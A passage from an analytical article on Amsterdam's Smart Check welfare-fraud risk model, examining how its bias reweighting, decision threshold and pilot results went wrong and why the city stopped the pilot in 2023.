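| Western, not worthy | 600 | 500 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 600 | 500 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 400 | 500 | 1.25 |

The model then learns as if half of each group needed investigating. Amsterdam's weights moved in these directions. Reweighting would partly undo the error if caseworkers had been too ready to find fault with non-Western applicants, but it would make the model less accurate about both groups if the difference between them was real.

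*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on 3,000 simulated datasets with accurate labels. The formula brought the groups' false negative rates closer together, but when the group with more cases was a minority, about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more of that group's cases. Overall accuracy barely changed, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. Ionescu and colleagues had medicine in mind, where a missed case is plainly bad. A welfare applicant whose case is missed may avoid an investigation, or may owe a larger debt when the city finds the error later.

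On the old applications, Amsterdam's correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Before the correction, the model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people. That gap widened afterwards too, but the city didn't know because it had not tested for parenthood. De Zwart warned officials in a letter that equal averages for migrants could still hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

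### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, this time with consequences for the people it flagged. The city had already described the model's advantages in *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's page on Smart Check, part of a government website that lists public bodies' algorithms. The pilot results in Lighthouse Reports' audit support none of its three main claims:

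| What the city claimed | What happened in the pilot |
|---|---|
| It treats people more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics | It wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others |
| It judges which applications need investigating better than a staff member | It was about as likely as the old process to find them |
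| It leads to fewer needless investigations | It mostly led to more investigations |

The register now lists the algorithm as out of use but still includes the claims. They are based on the earlier tests, so they may have been an honest summary when the city wrote them.

The accounts of the pilot also conflict. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the city's final evaluation found that the model performed better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the evaluation's analysis of bias was inconclusive. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the two could not be compared directly. If Lighthouse Reports is right, "no better than staff" compares the model with how staff had done on earlier applications.

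A likely explanation for the extra flags, which Lighthouse Reports suggests, is that the threshold was too low because investigation-worthy cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. Suppose such cases made up 50 per cent of the training data but 7 per cent of new applications, and looked the same in both. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying by 7/93 to allow for the lower base rate gives odds of 0.096, or a probability of about 9 per cent. A threshold of 0.56 would normally imply that a needless investigation is slightly worse than a missed error, but under these assumptions it would imply that a missed error is about ten times worse than a needless investigation.

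A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags but might not have removed the new bias, which Lighthouse Reports could not explain. Chance may partly explain it. The audit gives no confidence intervals, but if half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a gap of 22 per cent would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in rates would run from about −1 to +5 percentage points. This includes zero, so there might be no real bias. If the model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, the interval would just exclude zero.

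The flags' measured accuracy also depended on the judgment of the staff who checked them. Suppose the model flagged 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and half of each group had done nothing wrong. If staff cleared all 50 innocent Dutch applicants but only 40 of the 50 innocent non-Dutch applicants, the audit would show more wrongful flags for Dutch people even though the model had treated the groups alike. This can't by itself explain why the bias changed direction, since staff also judged the flags in the first test.

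The journalists acknowledge weaknesses in the audit. Privacy law kept the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement its reporters know of. The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding, though the overall results were similar.

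### Three readings of the failure

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. De Koning had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but he also valued the city's willingness to find out whether it worked instead of insisting that it must. On this reading, the testing succeeded because the city measured its own staff's bias, opened the model to journalists, and stopped when it could not rule out discrimination. The cost was €500,000 by the city's rough estimate, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The pilot also subjected real people to investigations. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the city could have spent the money on more staff for personal contact.

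De Zwart thinks the city followed every recommendation for responsible AI and still carried on with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He advised stopping because the algorithm would unavoidably risk automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it needed the algorithm. The pilot supports his second reason better than his first, since caseworkers also treated people unequally. One failed model doesn't prove that all such models will fail, but many opponents would object to an accurate one too. Van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International* that the human rights organisation called in June for a ban on governments' risk-profiling algorithms and wants public bodies to stop using them before any ban takes effect. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems for ministries, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions.

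Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping it was also a decision to return to caseworkers with their own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than officials. Their complaint has merit, because by June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process. But the evidence doesn't show that Smart Check and the caseworkers were equally biased, since the pilot may not have compared them on the same applications. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory.

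### Which steps failed

The evidence of a flaw is clearest for the threshold, which the city could have checked beforehand on a random sample of new applications. There is also evidence that the list of groups the city tested was flawed, because officials corrected one bias without seeing that another grew. The labels are suspect because they were subjective and because of how caseworkers had selected the cases, but no one trained a second model on better labels to find out how much the labels mattered.

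The reweighting is harder to judge. On old applications it did what the city asked, but the published results don't show how the uncorrected model would have performed in the pilot. No test result could show whether equal false positive shares were the right goal, and the city council didn't debate that choice before the pilot.

The interpretable model helped outsiders examine the system, but the published tests did not measure whether explanations helped staff catch a wrong flag or helped an applicant contest one.
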